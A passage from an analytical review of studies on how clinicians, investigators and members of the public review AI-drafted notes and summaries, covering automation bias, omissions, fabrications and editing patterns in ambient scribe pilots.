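That is a catch rate of 83%, close to the 80% in the two-tool example, but it comes from six readings of a single error. The physicians had also read the case and written their own note on it earlier, so the splint would have contradicted something they remembered. A splint is also a concrete action that a reader can check against the record. The physicians caught the error even though they were working fast, with a median time per note of 32 seconds with a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand.

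The drafts also contained six omissions. To see whether a physician would have included the missing items, Song and colleagues checked the notes that the six physicians had written by hand for those cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item.

This comparison supplies the human baseline that Biro's study lacks. An evaluator who counted omissions only in the drafts would have blamed the AI alone for omissions that were also common in the physicians' own notes. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were of little importance rather than critical to safety. That is plausible, but the figures do not establish it, since hurried doctors can also leave out important information.

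The other 15 handwritten notes did include the item. If those physicians did not add it back when they edited the AI draft, they may have over-relied on the draft, since they had thought the item worth including an hour or so earlier. The audit compared the omissions only with the handwritten notes, so it does not show whether they added it back.

The drafts may have influenced what the physicians wrote. On a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI drafts and 0.69 against the notes the same physicians had written by hand. Five of the six physicians ended up closer to the AI's wording than to their own. Keeping the AI's wording saved time and did no harm where the draft was right.

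Three other emergency physicians rated all three kinds of note from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

| Average rating | Written by hand | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise and, on these ratings, slightly less complete and less correct. The ratings are weak evidence of harm, because the raters agreed with one another least about correctness and each saw the same 50 drafts six times. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the edited notes still scored higher than the drafts for conciseness, but the other differences between them were no longer significant. Even so, the table shows no gain in accuracy from human review, apart from the five physicians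 who deleted the splint. When only one note in 50 contains a fabrication, reviewers have little to correct and many chances to remove something useful.

How clinicians edit a draft can also introduce errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly and changed others by giving the model instructions. Instructing the model took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A plausible reason is that each instruction produces new text that the doctor has to check. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations, so heavy editing did not necessarily mean that a draft was wrong.

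### When the AI recommends a diagnosis

Other experiments gave physicians a wrong conclusion instead of a faulty draft. Qazi and colleagues ran one in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional resources.

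The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half received unaltered recommendations. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given a set that included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

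These averages may understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered scores. If the scores cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound recommendations, the whole 14-point loss came from the three with wrong recommendations, where it would average 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average includes people whom the errors could not have influenced.

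However, the comparison group received good advice, and no group worked without advice. Part of the difference in scores could therefore reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from wrong advice. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone might still have scored lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer.

A trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that this missed benefit may be small. They gave 50 physicians complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). However, those physicians had to question the model themselves, while Qazi's participants received a ready-made recommendation. GPT-4 alone scored 92% in the same trial, so good advice was available. It is hard to say how much of the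 14-point gap in Qazi's study reflects physicians being misled and how much reflects them going without help.

All the physicians in the trial had taken the same 20-hour course. As Sánchez points out, the trial shows that the training did not prevent the effect in these physicians. It does not show whether the training reduced the effect, because there was no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or as many as 30.

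In 2017, Lyell and colleagues compared prescribing with and without computer alerts. They had 120 senior medical students enter prescriptions in a simulated system, where each scenario included one drug that was clearly unsafe for the patient. Without alerts, the students prescribed the unsafe drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%. When the system warned against a safe drug and gave no alert about the unsafe one, the students prescribed the unsafe drug in 78% of scenarios.

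Students missed the unsafe drug 29 percentage points more often with the faulty alert system than with no alerts, though well over half of those who missed it with the faulty system would probably have missed it anyway. False warnings had a larger effect. Students left out the safe drug in 64% of scenarios with a false warning, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. They had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which was one click away.

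Of the errors in these older studies, the silent alert is most like an omission in a summary, because it gives the reader nothing to look up. A small British study gave a similar result. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Sánchez treats this result as only preliminary because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

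Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists rating 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

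These results concern advice, and readers may treat a summary differently because it seems to offer facts rather than an opinion. The results are best used as evidence that trained people can follow a machine's advice even when the information in front of them contradicts it. The percentages come from studies of alerts, mammograms and written diagnostic cases, and may not apply to summaries.

### How far the numbers carry into a clinic

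These experiments tested few clinicians and even fewer errors in drafts. Five of Biro's 20 physicians flagged the child's ketoacidosis, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49% for the share of similar physicians who would do so. Recruiting 200 physicians would narrow that interval but wouldn't show how they handle other errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. Biro's results are based on four errors, and the Seoul catch rate is based on one. A study with 20 physicians and 40 different errors would provide better evidence about summaries in general than one with 200 physicians and four errors.

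The time limits were also artificial. Small and colleagues think that theirs may have been too strict and may have increased the number of errors that residents let through. On a real ward, a resident usually knows something about the patient before writing the discharge summary, but also has other patients waiting and doesn't have ten uninterrupted minutes set aside to read the chart. It isn't clear whether catching errors is harder in the experiment or on the ward.

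Errors were common in most of these experiments: they affected 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's test, half of the recommendations that Qazi's second group received, and every scenario that Lyell's students saw with the faulty alerts. Whether these rates are higher than in practice depends on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial ambient scribes and found that between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained a failure, depending on the standard. AI models checked the notes, and changing only their instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

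Real notes may be wrong more often than Biro's drafts if errors are defined loosely, but errors as serious as a missed ketoacidosis are surely much rarer than one draft in 18. If the low-prevalence effect applies to clinical text, clinicians would miss a larger share of these serious errors at work than in these experiments.

The absence of a real patient probably had the opposite effect, leading physicians to miss more errors than they would in practice, because overlooking the child's symptoms would have harmed no one. A family doctor may also know the child, remember an earlier blood test or phone the parents. None of that was possible with a simulated message, and no study here measured how much it would help.

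Reports from clinics suggest that doctors handle drafts differently in practice than in experiments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they did use, whereas 35% to 45% of the physicians in Biro's study sent the faulty drafts unedited. The extra editing is only partly reassuring, because some of Biro's physicians edited a faulty draft and still sent the error.

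## Experiments on how summaries sway general readers

Lyell tested 120 medical students, the largest group in the clinical experiments. The others tested 50 people or fewer, which makes it hard to vary one feature of a summary at a time and still detect an effect. Members of the public are easier to recruit, so researchers can test narrower questions, such as whether it matters if a reader sees the summary before the source. But these readers mostly judged products and trivia, with little at stake.

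### Reading the summary first

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 American adults to judge four products that a friend supposedly wanted: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description. Some then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, while others saw the reviews first. After each step, they used five-point scales to rate how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

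The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries from spring 2025 and rewrote each by hand into a favourable and an unfavourable version. For example, one version described a camera's autofocus as fast and the other described it as slow. The reviews shown for each product were real, and were either all favourable or all unfavourable. Each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews, so the summary contradicted the reviews for two of the four products.

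Wang and colleagues measured how far each source moved a rating in its own direction:

influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × direction

Direction is +1 for a favourable source and −1 for an unfavourable one. On average, summaries moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points. The table breaks down this shift for a participant with an average prior rating, using the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

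| Points moved towards the summary | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Summaries had more than twice as much influence when they came first (0.89 points versus 0.39, averaged over both versions). Reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two disagreed, reviews moved ratings about 0.7 points more than summaries did.

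Some of the effect of unfavourable summaries may come from the rating scale. Sellers write flattering descriptions, so many ratings were probably high already, and a rating of 4 can rise by one point but fall by three. The model adjusts for the earlier rating, though perhaps not completely.

The result for conflicting sources is fairly good news for human review, since people who started with a misleading summary changed their minds once they read the source. But the source in this experiment was four short reviews on the next screen, and everyone saw them. An investigator who has read in a summary that the tile importer runs a seasonal business has to decide to open the transaction list, and then find one transfer in it. She also normally reads the summary first, because it would save her little time after reading the file.

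### What people thought had influenced them

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the changes in their ratings suggested that it had influenced them more than the reviews in 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues call it unrecognised reliance when people discount a summary but are still influenced by it.

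The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers' measure of influence may account for part of the gap. Suppose a participant reads an unfavourable summary, lowers her rating from 4 to 2, then reads four angry reviews and leaves it at 2. By the formula, the summary had two points of influence and the reviews had none. But she may have stayed at 2 because the reviews confirmed the summary, and without them she might have returned to 3. If she then ranks the reviews as more helpful than the summary, she may be right.

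A bank should be wary of asking investigators how much they depend on a summary, because they could honestly answer "not much" even if their first impression of the customer came from it.

### When a summary turns a bad review into a good one

Wang and colleagues rewrote their summaries by hand, whereas Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, used summaries in which a language model had changed the tone of a review. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

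The gap is about 31 percentage points, which makes people 60% more likely to buy, not "32% more likely" as stated in the paper's abstract.

That gap doesn't apply to AI summaries in general, because the researchers chose extreme examples. Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that every summary in the experiment had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. The experiment therefore shows how much such an error can matter once it has happened. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models on 1,000 Amazon reviews, and only about 4% of the summaries made this error. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 31 points, the average increase over all summaries would be little more than one point. Another 3% to 7%, depending on the model, turned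 a negative review neutral, which may also have made the product more attractive. But the most common change was from positive to neutral, which presumably discourages buyers.

Even the 4% is uncertain, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the tone of each text. Its labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one wrong label. Three of the four models appeared to change the tone of between 14.5% and 16% of the Amazon reviews, so labelling mistakes could account for a good part of that. (The mistakes are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label.)

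One of the paper's examples also shows how difficult it is to judge whether a summary has changed the framing. A customer praises a tablet's apps and speed, complains about its storage and battery, and says he is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, which counts as a change of framing. But the summary mentions the good and bad points and ends with the return, and many readers would call it accurate. A peer reviewer made a similar objection, that choosing what to emphasise is a normal part of summarising.

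Live Science reports that the AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products", but that figure comes from a different task, in which models had to say whether news stories from after their training cutoff were true. The shoppers never saw those answers, so the purchasing result does not show how people respond to such hallucinations.

The purchasing result doesn't isolate the effect of framing either. A summary can become more positive because the model left out a complaint, softened it or invented praise. It may also persuade because it is shorter and tidier than the customer's review. To separate these effects, researchers would need to add a group that reads faithful summaries of the same reviews and, ideally, another that reads summaries in which only the emphasis has changed.

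Wang and colleagues' experiment changed "fast" to "slow", which alters a factual claim as well as the tone. So neither experiment tests wrong emphasis alone, as when the tile importer's summary mentions the $48,000 transfer only in its last line.

### Doubting an answer and checking it

Both experiments recorded what people decided but did not show whether they had doubted the summary. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on assistants that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to their users. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification and from reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). It also separates attempted from successful verification, much as the earlier formula separated the share of claims checked from the chance of finding an error.

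Their table classifies 18 studies by what each examined. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. None examined both scepticism and verification, so these studies cannot show whether doubt leads people to check.

Two experiments give some reason to think that doubt often isn't enough to stop people from accepting an AI's false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe one in which a warning that AI was the source made people trust it less in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. In the other, researchers put plausible misinformation into a model's answers and logged how 77 people worked with it. Those who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly, and some people accepted false information after hesitating over it.

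Wang and colleagues' participants also noticed when something was wrong. The share who said they had enough information fell from 89.3% when the summary and reviews agreed to 80.6% when they conflicted. Still, most were content to decide using sources that contradicted each other. Participants could not look for more information, so the experiment did not measure how many would have done so.

The cues that made people more careful were usually specific. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A general warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

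A plausible explanation is that a general warning gives the reader no reason to check one sentence rather than another. A doctor who was told that the scribe sometimes invents medications would know to check the metformin line. A warning that summaries sometimes leave out payments would help an investigator less, because she would still have to go through the whole transaction list.

### Too little weight on the AI, and less effort

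*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people give AI too little weight, rather than accepting whatever it produces, and so do worse than they could when it is right.

Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20, and learned after each answer whether the statement was true.

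In the first stage, participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did worse than the AI when it was confident, but made up for this on statements where it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded how long people spent on each statement, whether they clicked the search link and whether they reported using an outside source. People put in less effort when the AI was confident. Someone can check less for this reason and still not follow the AI, because effort determines how much evidence people gather for themselves, while the weight they give the AI's prediction determines how they combine it with that evidence.

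Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, which is odds of 9 to 1. Because it sounds so sure, the reader only skims the first search result, which seems to contradict the statement. A skim like that deserves little weight, say 3 to 1 against. Combining the two gives

9/1 × 1/3 = 3/1

or a 75% chance that the statement is true. But the reader trusts what she found and treats it as 20 to 1 against. Her odds become 9 to 20, or about 31%, and she answers "false". She has made less effort because of the AI and has still overruled it.

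This example fits Agarwal and colleagues' explanation. Participants responded to the AI's prediction about as much as they should have, but they were overconfident in their own information. Their effort did drop, but this made that information only slightly less accurate.

People can also give the AI too little weight overall while accepting most of its mistakes. Suppose the AI judges 100 statements, is 90% sure of each answer, and gets 90 right. People accept 80 of the right answers and six of the ten wrong ones, so they score 84, when copying the AI would have scored 90. By the definitions used for summaries, their under-reliance is 11% and their over-reliance is 60%. They would appear too trusting in a trial that measured only how often they accepted the AI's errors, but too skeptical in one that compared their total score with the AI's.

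The best fact-checking policy Agarwal and colleagues found let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and gave the rest to people. This policy would be hard to apply to case summaries. The tile importer's summary comes without a calibrated probability that it is complete, and overlooking a payment would not necessarily lower the model's confidence.

Overconfidence may also work differently with summaries. The fact-checkers could overrate their own evidence, but an investigator who has read only the summary has no independent evidence about the customer. After a few minutes, the summary's claim that "this is a seasonal business" may feel like her own conclusion. If she is overconfident in her judgement, she may then keep believing it even when the transaction list contradicts it. No experiment here tested this, but it would fit the strong effect of seeing a summary first.

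### From shoppers to investigators and clinicians

Professionals know more than these participants, so they have something to compare a summary with. This helps a doctor who remembers the visit more than it helps an AML investigator who has never dealt with the customer. The investigator resembles the shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study in that respect, because the researchers chose products whose appeal depends little on personal taste. The effect of reading a summary first therefore seems more likely to carry over to the investigator than to a family doctor who has known the patient for ten years.

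The size of the effect may be different in anti-money-laundering investigations. A rating of a dog leash has no right answer, so moving towards the summary isn't an error like closing a suspicious case. An investigator also has to give reasons for her recommendation, which could lead her to reread the file, although she could also take the reasons from the summary.

Liability should make professionals more careful, since a missed error can cost them far more than the 35 cents a fact-checker lost, but it hasn't stopped some lawyers from filing citations that an AI had made up. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for this, even though lawyers are trained to check citations and have a strong reason to do so. They also cite a public database of 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. The database can't show how often liability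 works, because nobody has counted the filings in which a lawyer caught the error first.

Habit is the hardest thing to reproduce with online volunteers. Wang and colleagues expected their survey to take about ten minutes, and Agarwal and colleagues' participants judged 30 or 40 statements. An investigator may read that many summaries in a few days and continue for years. The fact-checkers also learned after every statement whether they had been right, so they could notice when they had trusted the AI too much or too little. An investigator who closes the tile importer's case gets no such feedback, and neither experiment tested how carefully she would check summaries after reading a thousand of them.

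## Clinical summaries and scribes in daily use

Clinicians who use an ambient scribe at work read hundreds of drafts. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, one physician produced 809 notes with a scribe. Pilots like this one measure how many errors clinicians report in the drafts and how much of the text they change, but rarely how many errors remain in the signed notes, where they can reach a patient.

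### What physicians found in their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the Davis pilot, which ran in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians, all volunteers, used the scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The paper does not name the product or its model. The hospital asked each physician to check 20 drafts for four kinds of problem. The physicians scored how much harm each problem could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). They rated 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

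| Problem | Drafts affected, of 356 | Scored 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion is something said during the visit that the scribe misused, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. An omission is anything the scribe left out that the physician would have included in a note written without AI.

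The 23 problems with a score of 4 or 5 occurred in 19 drafts. The physicians noticed no serious error in the other 337 drafts (94.7% of the total), so the figure quoted in the press is correct for the rated drafts. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share with a serious error runs from about 3% to 8%.

Some of these errors resemble the constructed case of the woman with the sore knee. One draft wrongly said a patient had diabetes, and another wrongly said a patient should continue the current dose of metformin. A third left out a CT scan the physician had discussed.

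Fabrications were serious more often than omissions (9 of 41, against 7 of 64), but two of the three most harmful errors in the San Francisco emergency summaries were omissions. Both studies found too few serious errors to show which kind is more dangerous. The Davis physicians also judged their own visits without a transcript, so anything the scribe left out and the physician had also forgotten would not appear in the table.

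A pilot in Hawaii gave similar results. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians who used a scribe from Abridge to produce more than 25,600 notes between December 2024 and February 2025. The clinicians rated 494 notes, giving 86.6% a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 82.5% a 4 or 5 for thoroughness. About one in 20 of the rated notes got a 1 or 2 for accuracy.

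### Summaries of a hospital stay

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a pilot with 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) on a 24-bed unit from August to October 2025. Each night, a tool built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital course summaries from the notes in patients' charts. The physicians received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. They used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%.

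They also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. In their judgement, 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them, 11 had some potential for mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's article gives 21 for mild harm, but that would bring the total to 110.)

The draft rated as having potential for moderate harm said the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It didn't say that the patient had finished a nine-day course, or that the oral antibiotics were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk, so physicians who rate drafts can overstate a danger as well as miss one.

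According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the missing items were events after the overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the notes. Others were details that the model had not identified as important. A physician on the ward that morning would probably notice that the morning's events were missing, but the absence of an old laboratory result is easier to overlook.

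April Liang, a hospitalist and co-author of the study, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but mattered to the patient's regular doctors. She told Stanford that the tool highlighted things she "wasn't fully aware of". However, if the draft had left out the anaemia, a physician in her position might not have known to report the omission.

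The physicians also chose which drafts to rate. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used, but for only 12 of the 165 discharges where they used none of the AI text. They reported potential for harm in 12 of these 100 drafts. If, for example, 9 of the 12 were drafts they had used and 3 were drafts they had not used, the same rates applied to all 384 discharges would give about 17% instead of 12%. The 12% could instead be too high if physicians were more likely to send feedback when a draft annoyed them.

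Missing or confusing information was also a more common complaint than fabrication in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on a tool that summarises charts inside the health record. One summary called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe" when it was "moderate".

### Errors that the raters missed

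The Davis and Stanford pilots counted only the errors that physicians noticed, so they counted a draft as good if its physician overlooked the error. That may be partly why their results look much milder than Biro's, where physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

If physicians recognise a share *s* of the drafts with a serious error, and raise no false alarms, then

reported rate = true rate × *s*

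The Davis physicians reported a serious error in 5.3% of drafts. The table shows what that would mean for three assumed values of *s*.

| Share of faulty drafts recognised | True share with a serious error | Share with a serious error that the physician missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| 33% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

The same 5.3% could therefore result from very good or very poor review. The lowest value is probably too low for Davis, because those physicians had held the conversations themselves and were filling in a form that asked about errors. They may have been less alert with the other 7,189 notes, which had no such form.

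The volunteers were early adopters, so they may have been unusual as well. Despite reminders, they completed only 356 of the roughly 620 ratings the hospital requested. If they skipped the form on their busiest days, the results leave out the notes they had least time to check.

Independent raters avoid part of this problem. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital judged 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which text came from the model. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's summary in 95.5%, and both rejected the AI summary in 3.1%. These ratings don't establish safety, but unlike the Davis and Stanford pilots, the study put physicians' own summaries through the same review.

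A direct test would count errors in notes before and after review. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of ambient scribes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This suggests that people can review machine-made notes well. But a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, so these errors may be easier to spot than a language model's.

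### What an unedited note can mean

Physicians in the Davis pilot left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Technical problems limited the note-by-note editing data to those 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. The press also reported the figure, as nearly 15% of the Davis notes. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, wrongly applies it to the whole pilot and treats it as a sign that physicians stop scrutinising drafts when the tool is nearly always right.

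The 143 unedited notes are weak evidence of carelessness. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 could have been correct. If serious errors were as common in the 960 notes as in the rated drafts, and physicians left notes unedited regardless of errors, about eight of the 143 would have contained a serious error. The true number could be higher or lower, because Taylor and colleagues were still studying how the editing data relate to the ratings.

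Heavy editing doesn't show that a draft was bad. The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis changed a median of 34.4% of the text, compared with 8.3% for the family doctors. Yet the specialists reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated. They were presumably rewriting accurate text to suit their specialty, although the editing figure comes from only 21 notes, which may not be among those 26.

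In Hawaii, clinicians said that 21.1% of the notes they rated needed no edits. This doesn't show that they were less careful than the Davis physicians, because they reported the figure themselves, while the Davis figure comes from software that compared the draft with the final note. The scribes may also have differed in quality.

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* advises against using the similarity between a draft and the final note to measure correctness or safety, because a clinician can accept a wrong note word for word.

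### What clinicians change

The content of the edits is more informative than their number. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 200 notes that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, wrote with two commercial scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Software marked every difference between the draft and the final text, and eight coders gave each of the 713 edited passages one or more labels.

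| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and laboratory orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Technical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Certainty and politeness | 7.2% |

Clinicians evidently change the content of AI drafts as well as the wording. One draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Another edit changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. But a clinician also replaced "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name for the same drug, so an edit about a medication may correct a dangerous error or merely follow a convention.

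Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. Their study shows what clinicians attend to when they make changes, but not how many errors clinicians leave in place.

For a companion study, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians about why they edit the drafts. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, fewer than mentioned specialty detail (25), billing and legal requirements (25), or making the note professional and quick to read (26).

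The accuracy problems could be serious. Scribes recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, and picked up a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy when a nurse entered the room. Clinicians also edited notes for reasons that had little to do with the scribe's mistakes. A neurosurgeon, for instance, made sure the history recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation.

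Clinicians may edit the wording of a diagnosis for several reasons. One clinician complained that the scribe turned "possibly this" into a definite statement. Another writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians who replaced part of a draft added cautious wording more often than they removed it. That could mean the drafts were too definite, the clinicians were protecting themselves, or both.

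Clinicians may also find it more natural to add text than to delete it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added a median of 50 words per draft across 248 drafts and deleted a median of zero. They may have repaired omissions and let fabrications through, but the medians don't establish this. If a scribe fabricates something in about one draft in nine, as the Davis physicians reported, most drafts contain no fabrications to delete, so the median deletion would be zero even if clinicians removed every fabrication.

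*Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates edits to hospital course drafts that most clinicians would make from edits that reflect personal preference. An editing rate that excluded personal preferences would measure draft quality better, but it would still omit errors that nobody edited.

Averages also hide large differences between clinicians. At Davis, physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified 28 clinicians, 13.5% of those studied, who made much larger changes than most of their colleagues, probably by restructuring whole drafts. A hospital's average could stay the same even if one physician stopped reading the drafts, especially if a colleague rewrote more.

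### Editing over months

If regular use makes clinicians complacent, they should edit less over time. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) looked for changes by comparing each clinician's first two months using the scribe with the period after that. The study covered 1,295 clinicians at Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden, between April 2024 and October 2025.

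| | First two months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, edited notes | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Notes with no recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

Neither figure suggests that clinicians became less careful. (The raw counts for the whole dataset give a lower share of unedited notes, about 37%.) The two figures are the best evidence so far against a steady decline in review, but they measure editing, and a clinician could keep shortening paragraphs out of habit after she had stopped checking the doses closely.

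The editing times are also a poor measure of how long clinicians spent reading, because they covered only the period between the first and last changes to the text. A doctor who read a draft for two minutes and then corrected one word would have recorded almost no editing time. If another doctor changed a word, took a ten-minute phone call and then changed a second word, the call would have counted as editing.

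It is also unclear what happened to the unedited notes. Clinicians may have accepted them as they were, edited them after transferring them to the health record, or discarded them and started again, which would be the opposite of over-reliance. Users reported all three habits to Sanmark and colleagues, who had no data on how common each was.

Working conditions may have helped keep editing steady. The Swedish scribe requires a review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the record, and managers can monitor editing rates. Clinicians had received about five hours of training. Some of the study's authors work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe, but the person who ran the statistical analysis does not.

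Clinicians at emergency departments in an American network showed no sign of rushing through AI drafts. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without Abridge's scribe across 14 departments. The clinicians typed 722 fewer characters for an AI-assisted note but spent about as long editing it as revising a conventional one. The median difference was 0.17 minutes, or 10 seconds (95% confidence interval −1.00 to +1.55 minutes).

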